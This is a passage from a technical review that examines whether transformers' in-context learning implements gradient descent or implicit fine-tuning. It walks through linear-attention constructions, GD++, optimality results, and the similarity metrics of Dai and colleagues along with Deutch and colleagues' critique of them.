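They began by averaging the weights of the trained layer with those of the construction. This is a demanding test because two networks can compute the same function even when the average of their weights computes a different one. For example, if a network multiplies its input by two numbers in turn, the pairs $(6, 1)$ and $(1, 6)$ both multiply the input by 6, but their average, $(3.5, 3.5)$, multiplies it by 12.25. Similarly, in linear attention, multiplying $PW_V$ by a nonzero constant and dividing $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ by the same constant leaves the output unchanged.

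After a single rescaling to remove this difference, the averaged layer had the same loss as the two original layers. Plots of the rescaled matrices also showed the pattern of the construction. The trained layer therefore resembles gradient descent in both its weights and its predictions.

Another test used inputs and labels outside the training range. With larger inputs, both models got worse at the same rate. Gradient descent fails there because its learning rate, which suits inputs between −1 and 1, is too high. This shared failure is more informative than a shared success, because a better regression method would not have to fail on the same inputs.

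For a single linear attention layer, however, testing agreement outside the training range provides less independent evidence than it seems to. The layer's output is a polynomial in the numbers in the prompt, and two polynomials that agree throughout the training range agree everywhere. Close agreement within that range therefore already implies much of the agreement outside it. The same test would be more informative for models with softmax attention or feed-forward networks, where this implication doesn't hold.

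Finally, von Oswald and colleagues applied the trained layer repeatedly, though they had trained it to be applied only once. Both the layer and gradient descent diverged quickly with full-size updates, but reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps when each update was scaled by 0.75. The layer had learnt an update that, like a gradient step, also works from the state left by earlier updates. A one-off shortcut to the answer might not work when repeated.

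### Several layers and GD++

With more than one layer, the trained transformers beat plain gradient descent with the same number of steps, even when gradient descent had tuned learning rates. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe the better models with a variant they called GD++. It adds a transformation of the inputs to each gradient step:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j.$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, and $\gamma$ is a tuned number. The transformation also applies to the query. A single linear attention head can perform both operations if its values contain the inputs as well as the prediction errors.

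The transformation helps when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues of $XX^{\top}$ measure this steepness. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If the eigenvalues are 5 and 1, the best learning rate is $1/3$, which reduces the error in both directions to two thirds of its size. A higher rate would overshoot further in the steep direction, and a lower rate would reduce the error more slowly in the flat direction.

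GD++ changes each eigenvalue from $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the eigenvalues 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, and the best gradient step now leaves about a fifth of the error. Von Oswald and colleagues extracted a similar $\gamma$, 0.099, from a two-layer model trained on one of their task distributions. In one dimension there is only one eigenvalue, so the transformation just rescales the problem and doesn't help.

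A model that applied the same layer twice matched GD++ in loss and in its inferred weight vectors, and averaging its weights with those of a GD++ construction still produced a working model. A model with five separate layers also aligned almost perfectly with GD++, but only after each GD++ step was given its own learning rate and its own $\gamma$, for a total of ten parameters.

The averaging test failed for the five-layer model, because simple rescaling no longer prevented the loss from rising, except with some random seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that scale factors in different layers influence one another, so one correction per layer is not enough. This explanation is plausible, and the failure doesn't show that the model uses an algorithm other than gradient descent. But without a successful test, the weights no longer support the claim, and the only remaining evidence is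 that the model behaves similarly to gradient descent.

The behavioural evidence is also weaker for the five-layer model, which matched GD++ less closely far outside the training range. To keep training stable, the researchers had limited all token values to between −10 and 10 after every step, in both the transformer and the gradient descent models. Both losses therefore level off for large inputs, and this shared limit may explain some of the remaining agreement there.

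### How much a close match can show

Early in training, the deeper transformers also aligned well with plain gradient descent, and GD++ became the clearly better description only later. A researcher who had tested only plain gradient descent would have found a high similarity and could have concluded that the transformers were implementing it.

Methods that solve the same problem tend to produce similar vectors. Suppose the true weights are $(1, 1)$ and the eigenvalues for the two directions are again 5 and 1. Five steps of gradient descent from zero, with a learning rate of 0.2, give $(1, 0.67)$. Exact least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest squared error in a single calculation, gives $(1, 1)$. The cosine similarity between the two answers is 0.98, so by this measure a transformer that solved the problem exactly would look very similar to one that took five gradient steps.

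Researchers therefore have to compare a similarity score with the scores of alternative algorithms, preferably on problems where the algorithms give different results. In the example, the length of the vectors or the error in the flat direction would distinguish the two methods better than the angle does.

### What the training loss favours

The experiments with one layer have a mathematical explanation. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, determined which weights minimise the loss of a single linear attention layer. They assumed normally distributed inputs and task weights drawn from a normal distribution around zero. The best layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which means that it multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step. In a direction where the inputs have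 variance $\lambda_i$, this matrix multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. For two dimensions with variances of 4 and 1 and a prompt of ten examples, the factors are 0.20 and 0.63. With a thousand examples they approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances. The second term in the denominator keeps the step small when there is little data.

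The matrix is part of the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. It reflects the training inputs on average and can't adjust to a prompt with unusual inputs.

If the inputs have $d$ dimensions and a variance of 1 in every direction, the factor is $n/(n+d+1)$ and the layer does ordinary gradient descent. For ten examples in ten dimensions, the learning rate is $10/21$, and the model's expected squared error after the step is still 52 per cent of what it would be if it always answered zero. Ten noiseless examples are enough to determine the ten unknown weights exactly, but one layer of linear attention takes a gradient step because it can do no better.

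Mahankali and colleagues reached a similar result for a different distribution of data in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023). Such theorems identify the weights that minimise the loss but don't establish whether training reaches them. Zhang and colleagues proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, reaches the optimum. Their proof requires starting weights that satisfy a balance condition, and they left other random starting points for future work.

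Ahn and colleagues have weaker results for deeper models. They found critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero, but did not prove that these are the best possible weights. One of these critical points corresponds to GD++ when the inputs vary equally in all directions. In experiments with three layers, training produced weights with the predicted structure and a loss close to zero.

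The optimal model can also differ from standard gradient descent. *Context Collapse* analyses a linear transformer with two layers that share their weights, on two-dimensional problems. For prompts with fewer than 15 examples, the optimal matrix only rescales the gradient. With 15 or more, it also rotates the gradient, so the model no longer follows the direction of steepest descent, even after rescaling. The model still computes a gradient, but whether this counts as gradient descent is partly a matter of definition.

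*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that recurrent networks also learn to take one gradient step when trained on the same task. These networks have no attention layer. They read the examples one after another and keep a running summary. Whether a network learns gradient descent therefore depends on the task and the training loss as well as on the architecture.

### Moving towards standard transformers

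Softmax attention doesn't quite match gradient descent, even with two heads. Von Oswald and colleagues found that adding layer normalisation, which standardises the numbers in each token's vector, also raised the loss and weakened the alignment. They suggested that the normalisation discards information about the inputs and labels.

For softmax attention, the gap may shrink with very long prompts. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that the analysis of how linear attention trains on these regression tasks also applies to softmax attention in the limit of infinitely many examples. For normally distributed inputs, the reason is that softmax weights each example by $\exp(x_i \cdot q)$, which shifts the mean of the inputs by an amount proportional to $q$. The average label therefore grows in proportion to the query, as it does in a gradient step. This argument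 fails with only a handful of examples, because the average can't exceed the largest label.

In another experiment, inputs and labels were separate tokens. A two-layer transformer learnt to match one step of gradient descent rather than two, and training took about ten times as long. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each input token began to depend strongly on the neighbouring label token. Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that the first layer combines each input with its label and the second performs the gradient step. They couldn't train this model with linear attention alone, so they used softmax in the first layer.

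In this experiment, each input token took its label from the token after it. Language models such as GPT can't do this, because a causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. They would have to combine the input and label at the label token instead. The mask also changes what stacked layers compute, because early demonstrations can't use later ones.

The earlier example with the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ shows the effect. Without a mask, the first layer reduces the two labels to 1 and 2. With a mask, the first pair attends only to itself, so its label falls only to 1.8. The prediction for the query after the first layer is 3 in both cases, but with the mask the second layer raises it to 4.74 instead of 4.5. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim et al., 2023) showed that, under a particular construction, a masked model follows online gradient descent,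 which processes the examples in sequence and may not reach the least-squares solution even with unlimited examples.

### Other algorithms in larger models

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) compared trained transformers with gradient descent, least squares, and ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The best match depended on the model's depth and the amount of noise in the labels. Shallow models behaved more like gradient descent, and larger ones more like ridge regression or exact least squares.

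Linear attention doesn't rule out such solutions. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer with linear attention that outputs the least-squares prediction for problems with one input dimension:

$$\hat{y}(u) = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar{x}).$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means of the inputs and labels, $V$ is the variance of the inputs, and $C$ is the covariance of the inputs and labels. For the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and the query $u = 3$, the formula gives the correct answer, $3 + 2 \cdot 1.5 = 6$, without any intermediate steps. Training may produce other weights in this case too.

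Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked at how the prediction improves from layer to layer in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*. They found that the layers kept pace with Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In their version, the method builds up an approximation $M$ to the inverse of the curvature matrix $S$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_kSM_k.$$

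Each iteration of Newton's method squares the factor by which the error has shrunk so far. If the method starts from $M_0 = \eta I$, its estimate after $k$ iterations equals the gradient descent estimate after $2^k$ steps. In the running example, gradient descent predicts 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63 after one to four steps. Newton's method starts at 3 and predicts 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98 after one to three iterations.

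The two methods can therefore be distinguished only by the rate of improvement across layers, because a suitable number of gradient steps always gives the same prediction as any single layer. Fu and colleagues reported that each of the middle layers achieved roughly three Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match that progress. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also cites the Newton-like convergence of multi-layer models as a challenge to the gradient descent account.

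GD++ lies between the two positions. Von Oswald and colleagues noted that its transformation of the inputs resembles a crude approximation to the inverse of $XX^{\top}$, which Newton's method uses. The dispute about deep linear models therefore mainly concerns how they use curvature, and almost nobody argues that they run plain gradient descent.

Depending on its training data, a transformer can learn a method that involves no gradient descent. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of different regression tasks used in training. With few tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had stored them and used the prompt to work out which one applied. Above a certain number of tasks, it behaved like ridge regression and could also solve new tasks.

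Suppose that all training tasks had a slope of either 1 or 4, with some noise in the labels. Given the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, a model that chooses between stored slopes would pick 1, which fits better than 4, and would predict about 3 for $x = 3$. One step of gradient descent gives the same prediction in the running example, but for a different reason.

Von Oswald and colleagues found no such change in their single linear layer, which aligned closely with gradient descent even when trained on a fixed set of 128 tasks. Such a layer may have too few parameters to store the tasks, which would partly explain why it learns a general method. A language model has billions of parameters and can store a great deal.

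### Starting points and dependent examples

Most of these studies draw the task weights from a distribution centred on zero. Xie and colleagues centred it on a nonzero vector $w_\star$, so that the training tasks had something in common. It then makes sense to start gradient descent at $w_\star$ instead of zero, so the initial guess for a query $x$ is $w_\star \cdot x$.

Linear attention cannot add this guess when the query token's label position contains a zero, because every term in its output multiplies the query by sums over the demonstrations. If all demonstrations were zero vectors, the layer would output zero, while gradient descent would still predict $w_\star \cdot x$.

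In experiments with ten dimensions and ten examples, adding attention heads lowered the loss until there were eleven heads, as a theorem by Xie and colleagues had predicted. But the loss stayed above that of one gradient step from $w_\star$, and the gap grew in proportion to the squared length of $w_\star$. With a trainable initial guess in the query token, a single head matched gradient descent again.

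They also state a theorem that, for infinitely long prompts and a non-zero $w_\star$, no setting of the weights makes the gradient of the training loss vanish. This seems to conflict with a short calculation. Their inputs are independent and have a variance of 1 in every direction, so the average of $y_i x_i$ over the prompt approaches the true weight vector as the prompt gets longer. A single head can compute this average, whatever the value of $w_\star$, so its error approaches zero, where the gradient vanishes. The missing initial guess is therefore a handicap for short prompts, which their experiments use, but it should matter less as the number of examples grows.

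Xie and colleagues also tried initial guesses in prompts for two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models rated how similar two sentences are, given ten labelled examples. A smaller model supplied a rough score for every sentence pair, and adding these scores to the prompt reduced the error. This doesn't test for gradient descent, because the scores would help almost any method.

Another common assumption is that the examples in a prompt are independent of one another. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied prompts in which nearby inputs resemble each other, as neighbouring pieces of real text do. If the query is independent of the examples and the correlations are weak compared with the length of the prompt, a prompt of $\ell$ examples is only as useful to linear attention as a shorter one of length

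$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell.$$

Here $\rho$ is the variance of the label noise, and $k_2$ measures the correlation among the examples and equals 1 if they are independent. If the labels are noiseless and $k_2 = 2$, forty correlated examples are equivalent to twenty independent ones.

When the query also resembled the examples just before it, the error fell, much more for softmax attention than for linear attention. Letey and colleagues suggest that softmax can concentrate on the most informative examples, while linear attention has to compress them all into a few sums. The constructions and optimality proofs mostly concern linear attention, so they may not describe what softmax models do with data structured like text.

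### The distance to pretrained language models

Von Oswald and colleagues called it "unreasonable to assume" that gradient descent on linear models explains the flexibility of large transformers, so they also tested a version in which a feed-forward network first transforms the inputs. The data were sine waves with random heights and shifts, with ten points from each curve. The trained transformer closely resembled a network whose last layer takes one gradient step on the same points. This extends the claim beyond linear functions, but the model still trained on prompts of labelled pairs from a single family of functions.

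Ahn and colleagues offer one reason to think that small models are informative about large ones. They cite work in which common training algorithms behaved similarly on linear transformers solving regression problems and on practical transformers learning language. But that similarity is in how the weights change during training, so it doesn't show that the trained models process a prompt in the same way.

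*In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the one-step construction to models that receive retrieved documents along with a question. In its simplified setting, a trained linear attention layer and the gradient descent predictor are nearly indistinguishable on held-out tasks. The paper presents the multi-step version only as a guide to the linear case, not as a literal account of what a language model with fixed weights computes.

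The strongest tests also require researchers to know which numbers are inputs and labels, which loss to use, and what the matching weights should look like. In the regression experiments they know all of this, so they can average two sets of weights or compare inferred weight vectors. For a language model reading film reviews, nobody has identified the small model whose parameters a forward pass might be updating, so there are no constructed weights to average with the language model's own. Fine-tuning the language model does provide gradients for comparison, but that comparison concerns the strong correspondence, which the regression experiments never tested.

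## Comparisons of in-context learning and fine-tuning on language tasks

In a study released in 2022 and published in conference proceedings in 2023, Dai and colleagues extended the claim from regression problems to ordinary language models. They gave two GPT models real classification tasks and tested whether demonstrations in the prompt change the models' predictions and attention in the same way as fine-tuning on those demonstrations.

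### Design and accuracy

The two models have 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The film reviews in the earlier example come from MR, one of the six datasets. The tasks in the other five are to classify sentences by sentiment into two classes (SST2) or five (SST5), separate subjective from objective sentences (Subj), sort news articles by topic (AGNews), and determine whether one statement follows from another (CB). The validation sets range from 56 examples for CB to 7,600 for AGNews.

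For each dataset, Dai and colleagues tried seven random seeds for choosing up to 32 demonstrations and kept the seed that gave the best in-context validation accuracy. They then fine-tuned the model on these demonstrations in a single pass. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with one update per demonstration, and changed only the key and value matrices. The loss was the usual language-modelling loss, so part of each update trained the model to predict the wording of a review, not its label.

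They also chose the learning rate from 36 candidates by validation accuracy. For the smaller model on SST5, none of the candidates beat the zero-shot result. A finer search found a rate that raised accuracy from 39.3 to 39.5 per cent, or two more correct answers out of 1,101.

| Dataset | 1.3B zero-shot | 1.3B fine-tuned | 1.3B in-context | 2.7B zero-shot | 2.7B fine-tuned | 2.7B in-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
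| SST2 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 95.0 |
| SST5 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 35.9 | 39.1 | 46.5 |
| MR | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 80.0 | 91.3 |
| Subj | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 86.1 | 90.3 |
| AGNews | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 39.8 | 65.7 | 80.3 |
| CB | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 55.4 |

On SST2, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while in-context learning raised it by 22.2. Averaged over the datasets, fine-tuning added about 9 points for the smaller model and 13 for the larger one, while in-context learning added about 20 and 22. Fine-tuning did better only on CB with the larger model, where it got one more of the 56 examples right.

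These accuracies rule out an exact equivalence between in-context learning and this kind of fine-tuning. Part of the gap in accuracy comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers picked demonstrations that worked well in the prompt and then fine-tuned for only one step on each. The accuracies leave open whether the two procedures push the model in the same direction.

### Four measures of similarity

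The first measure, Rec2FTP ("recall to finetuning prediction"), compares predictions. Let $F$ be the set of queries that the model gets wrong zero-shot and right after fine-tuning, and let $I$ be the set that it gets wrong zero-shot and right with demonstrations. Then

$$\text{Rec2FTP} = \frac{|F \cap I|}{|F|}.$$

On average, in-context learning corrected 85.56 per cent of the errors that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89.39 per cent in the larger one. This score ignores corrections that only in-context learning makes. If fine-tuning corrects the answers for 10 reviews and in-context learning corrects those 10 and 80 more, the score is 100 per cent. A method that answers nearly everything correctly will therefore score well however it works. On SST2, the smaller model's score of 91.84 per cent was slightly below its overall in-context accuracy of 92.7 per cent.

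SimAOU compares the changes in a layer's attention output. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the output of attention layer $l$ at the last token, scaled to length one, with a subscript for the setting: in-context learning (ICL), fine-tuning (FT) or zero-shot (ZSL). For each query and layer,

$$\text{SimAOU} = \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{ICL}} - h^{(l)}_{\text{ZSL}},\; h^{(l)}_{\text{FT}} - h^{(l)}_{\text{ZSL}}\big).$$

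This normalised SimAOU, averaged over queries, layers and datasets, was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one. When Dai and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning change with a random vector, the average was about zero. That baseline is easy to exceed, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles. The two models' averages correspond to angles of about 79 and 77 degrees, so even taken at face value they indicate only a weak tendency for the in-context learning and fine-tuning changes to point in the same direction.

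SimAM compares how the last token's attention is spread over the query text. For head $h$ in layer $l$, let $m^{(l,h)}$ be the list of attention weights before softmax, leaving out the demonstration tokens. The comparison is between

$$\cos\big(m^{(l,h)}_{\text{ICL}},\, m^{(l,h)}_{\text{ZSL}}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(m^{(l,h)}_{\text{ICL}},\, m^{(l,h)}_{\text{FT}}\big),$$

the similarity before and after fine-tuning. It rose from 0.338 to 0.442 in the smaller model and from 0.355 to 0.434 in the larger one. More than half of each rise comes from AGNews, where the similarity went from 0.152 to 0.496 and from 0.172 to 0.485. With the larger model, it did not change on SST2 and fell slightly on CB.

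The last measure concerns attention to the demonstrations. A fine-tuned model has no demonstrations in its prompt when it answers, so Dai and colleagues had to construct a substitute for its attention to them. During fine-tuning, they recorded the query vector of every training token. They then took the dot product of each with the query vector of the last token in the new prompt and summed over heads. Kendall's rank correlation compares the resulting order of tokens with their order by in-context attention:

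$$\tau = \frac{P_c - P_d}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training tokens, $P_c$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $P_d$ is the number in opposite orders. For example, the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B agree on two pairs and disagree on one, which gives $1/3$. The averages were 0.193 and 0.214, compared with about zero for random attention weights, so the rankings agreed on about 60 per cent of pairs, rather than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

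Deutch and colleagues later challenged these comparisons by examining the measures themselves and by testing models with random weights.

### Momentum attention

Dai and colleagues also used their explanation to design a new kind of attention. Gradient descent with momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each step, which often speeds up training. They regarded attention values as meta-gradients, so they added a decaying sum of earlier values to the attention output at position $t$:

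$$\text{MoAttn}(V, K, q_t) = \text{Attn}(V, K, q_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\eta^{\,t-i}\,v_i.$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, for instance, the preceding token's value counts for a half and the one before it for a quarter.

They trained two models with 350 million parameters from scratch, one with standard attention and one with momentum attention. On validation texts of 1,024 tokens, the momentum model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.14 for the standard model (lower is better). Its average in-context accuracy on six datasets was also higher, at 54.7 per cent compared with 51.9. The gains ranged from 0.3 points on PIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, to 6.3 on IMDB, another collection of film reviews.

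They took this as further support for the view that attention performs gradient descent. But the extra term also gives recent tokens more influence, which they noted helps language modelling. The term could therefore improve a model even if its attention values had nothing to do with gradients. Comparing the term with another way of favouring recent tokens, and training each design more than once, would have been more informative.

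The analogy to momentum is also loose. In the dual form, each meta-gradient is paired with a key, and its effect depends on the dot product of that key with the query vector. Momentum would keep those pairs together, but the added sum leaves out the keys, so it is the same for every query vector.

Dai and colleagues concluded that it is reasonable to understand in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, and called their comparisons "strong evidence". They noted that they studied only transformers, relied on linear attention in their derivation, used models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and tested only classification tasks. They did not list as a limitation that the scores could be positive for some other reason.

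### Agreement in the last layer, disagreement in the middle

*Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning* (Duan, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reported a much higher similarity. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples that come with a written instruction, such as "What is the sentiment of the movie review below?". The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters using LoRA, which keeps the original matrices fixed and trains small additions to them. They compared the hidden states of the last token after the last layer, the vectors from which the model computes its next-word probabilities.

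In each of 30 runs, Duan and colleagues picked an instruction, a demonstration and a query at random. The hidden state with the demonstration in the prompt had a similarity of about 0.9 to the hidden state after ten passes of tuning on that demonstration. Both had a similarity of almost zero to the zero-shot state. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is implicit instruction tuning.

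Reversing the demonstration's label made the similarity slightly lower and more variable, but it stayed high. It also stayed high when the demonstration was an English sentence with its Czech translation and the query was still a film review. An exact equivalence between in-context learning and fine-tuning would imply this, since it should hold for useless training examples too. A simpler explanation is that both procedures mainly teach the format, in which an answer follows the colon at the end of the prompt. Two models that predict similar next words will tend to have similar final states, even if they reached those states differently.

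Prompting with one demonstration and fine-tuning on a different one could separate these explanations. If the similarity were still about 0.9, it would have little to do with what the model learnt from either demonstration. Duan and colleagues always used the same demonstration for both. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the zero-shot state was also very similar to the other two, perhaps because the larger model needed only the instruction to produce the right kind of answer.

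They then looked at the other layers and found that similarity followed a U-shaped curve. All the states were similar in the lower layers, because the demonstration had hardly changed anything yet. The states from in-context learning and fine-tuning diverged in the middle layers and converged again towards the output.

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), two of whom had already worked on the critique by Shen and colleagues, found a similar pattern but drew the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to four billion parameters, until training converged on the demonstrations. They then compared attention outputs for 100 test examples from several datasets. The outputs after fine-tuning did not align with those under in-context learning, especially in the middle layers, where they expected the model to process the demonstrations as a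 whole. Alignment was better near the first and last layers.

The middle layers matter more for a claim about mechanism, because the last layer is so closely tied to the answer. Mishra and colleagues also compared whole attention outputs, not changes from zero-shot. The outputs from in-context learning and fine-tuning both depend heavily on the same pretrained weights, which should make them more alike, so a low similarity is hard to dismiss. Still, training to convergence is very different from taking one SGD step per example, so the result does not directly contradict the scores of Dai and colleagues.

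A second experiment trained the model's weights so that, given only the query, its attention outputs matched those of in-context learning. With four examples from SST2, the Qwen model reached 82.7 per cent accuracy this way, compared with 65.2 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples and 85.4 per cent for in-context learning. Fine-tuning after the matching step raised accuracy to 90.4 per cent. A fixed change to the weights can therefore reproduce much of the demonstrations' effect, although ordinary fine-tuning did not produce such a change.

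Mishra and colleagues also report that the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning were almost orthogonal to those from the matching step. This is limited evidence, because small unrelated changes to large matrices are usually close to orthogonal, and different weight changes can have the same effect.

### Scored examples and policy gradients

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extended the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of correct answers. Their prompts contain several of the model's own outputs for one input, each with a score, and ask for a better output. This is a different task from learning from input-label pairs. The counterpart of fine-tuning is REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes outputs more probable in proportion to their scores:

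$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{N}\big[(r_1 - b)\,g_1 + \dots + (r_N - b)\,g_N\big].$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the model's weights, $r_i$ is the score of output $y_i$, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average score. The vector $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of $y_i$, so a small step along it makes that output more likely.

Following von Oswald and colleagues, Kaneko and Baldwin wrote down weights for a linear attention layer whose key-query products equal the scores $r_i$ and whose values are the output vectors $y_i$. The layer adds $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_i y_i$ to the hidden state. If the scores average zero and the output matrix is the identity, this equals a REINFORCE step on the hidden state, not on the model's weights. They present the construction as an existence result and call the general relationship a "structural analogy".

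The theory concerns hidden states, but the comparison with actual REINFORCE training uses output probabilities. For each input, Kaneko and Baldwin sampled eight outputs. They measured how much each output's log-probability changed with the scored outputs in the prompt, and how much it changed after one REINFORCE step on the same outputs. They then computed the cosine similarity between the two lists of eight changes. The experiment covered five models from the Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the tasks were to improve prompts for reading comprehension and mathematics, and two were to write prompts that elicit harmful answers. The similarity exceeded 0.45 for every model and task. Averages for other learning rates and for four or eight samples were between 0.41 and 0.55.

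These numbers are larger than the SimAOU averages, but the vectors have only eight entries, and a shared tendency can easily raise their similarity. A model often becomes more likely to repeat text it has just seen in the prompt, and if the REINFORCE step used raw positive scores, it would also tend to make all eight outputs more likely. Even two lists of eight independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Subtracting the average score before the step would remove much of the similarity caused by this shared tendency.

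Kaneko and Baldwin also tested whether the models use the scores. The rank correlation between an output's score and its change in log-probability was between 0.44 and 0.74, and it fell to about zero when they shuffled the scores. But the prompts listed the outputs from worst to best, so a bias toward recent text could also produce the original correlation, and shuffling the scores would remove it in that case too. A more convincing control kept the outputs in the prompt but left out the scores. On the reading task, the correlation was then only 0.06, which is evidence against a recency effect if the outputs stayed in the same order.

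They then identified attention heads whose key-query products followed the scores. Halving the output of these heads weakened the correlation by 31 to 42 per cent, while halving the output of random heads weakened it by at most 4 per cent. This is good evidence that particular heads process the scores. But a model that reads the numbers and imitates the best examples would also need such heads, whether or not its computation resembles a gradient step.

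They also point out that the changes in log-probability shrank roughly as $1/N$ when the prompt contained more outputs, as the construction predicts. Softmax attention would tend to produce this anyway, because each example receives a smaller share of the attention as $N$ grows.

The shuffled scores and random heads were controls for the correlations, not for the cosine similarity with REINFORCE. Neither Kaneko and Baldwin nor Duan and colleagues measured their similarity scores in a model with random weights.

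## How the choice of metric inflates similarity

Two unrelated changes to a model can get a positive similarity score if the formula includes the same term in both. Deutch and colleagues found this problem in SimAOU, and a related one in SimAM, when they repeated Dai and colleagues' experiments with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, averaging over three random seeds. They proposed corrected versions of both measures but did not retest Rec2FTP or the Kendall correlation, which have other weaknesses.

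### Scaling the attention output

Dai and colleagues scaled every attention output to length one before subtracting the zero-shot output. This scaling leaves part of the unscaled zero-shot output $z$ in both the change from in-context learning and the change from fine-tuning. Without scaling, if in-context learning turns $z$ into $z + r$ and fine-tuning turns it into $z + r'$, subtracting $z$ leaves only $r$ and $r'$.

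Deutch and colleagues prove this for two random updates, each $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles to each other and to $z$, so three dimensions are enough to follow the calculation:

$$z = (1, 0, 0), \qquad r = (0, \sqrt{3}, 0), \qquad r' = (0, 0, \sqrt{3}).$$

The new outputs, $(1, \sqrt{3}, 0)$ and $(1, 0, \sqrt{3})$, both have length 2. Scaling them to length one halves every entry, and subtracting $z$ then leaves

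$$\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}, 0\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, 0, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

These vectors have length one, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 1/4. The updates themselves have a similarity of zero. The whole score comes from the first entry, because the scaling halved the old output in both cases.

Deutch and colleagues chose $\sqrt{3}$ to keep the numbers simple. They mention in a footnote that other lengths lead to slightly different scores, but they don't derive a general formula. It takes only a few more steps. Let $z$ have length one, let both updates have length $k$, and let $c = 1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$ be the factor that scales the new outputs to length one. The two changes are then $cr - (1-c)z$ and $cr' - (1-c)z$. Their dot product is $(1-c)^2$, and each has the squared length $(1-c)^2 + c^2k^2 = 2(1-c)$. Dividing one by the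 other gives

$$\text{score} = \frac{1-c}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}\right).$$

| Length of the updates relative to $z$ | Score of two unrelated updates |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.146 |
| 1.24 | 0.186 |
| 1.73 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.402 |
| No limit | approaches 0.5 |

The limit is 0.5 for a geometric reason. If the updates are very long, the three scaled outputs are almost perpendicular vectors of length one, so their tips form a nearly equilateral triangle. The two changes are the sides that start at the tip of $z$. They meet at close to 60 degrees, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5.

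Unrelated updates about 1.24 times as long as the zero-shot output would therefore score 0.186, the average that Dai and colleagues reported for the smaller model. This doesn't prove that their score arose this way, since they did not publish the lengths of the updates. Both updates would also have to be long to produce such a score. If their lengths differ, the score is the geometric mean of the two corresponding values in the table, so an update of length 1.73 from in-context learning and one of length 0.1 from fine-tuning would score only about 0.025.

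Deutch and colleagues measured how much the scaling matters in practice. Their results for ordinary fine-tuning were:

| Measure | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | AGNews | CB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised SimAOU | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.187 |
| SimAOU | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.102 |
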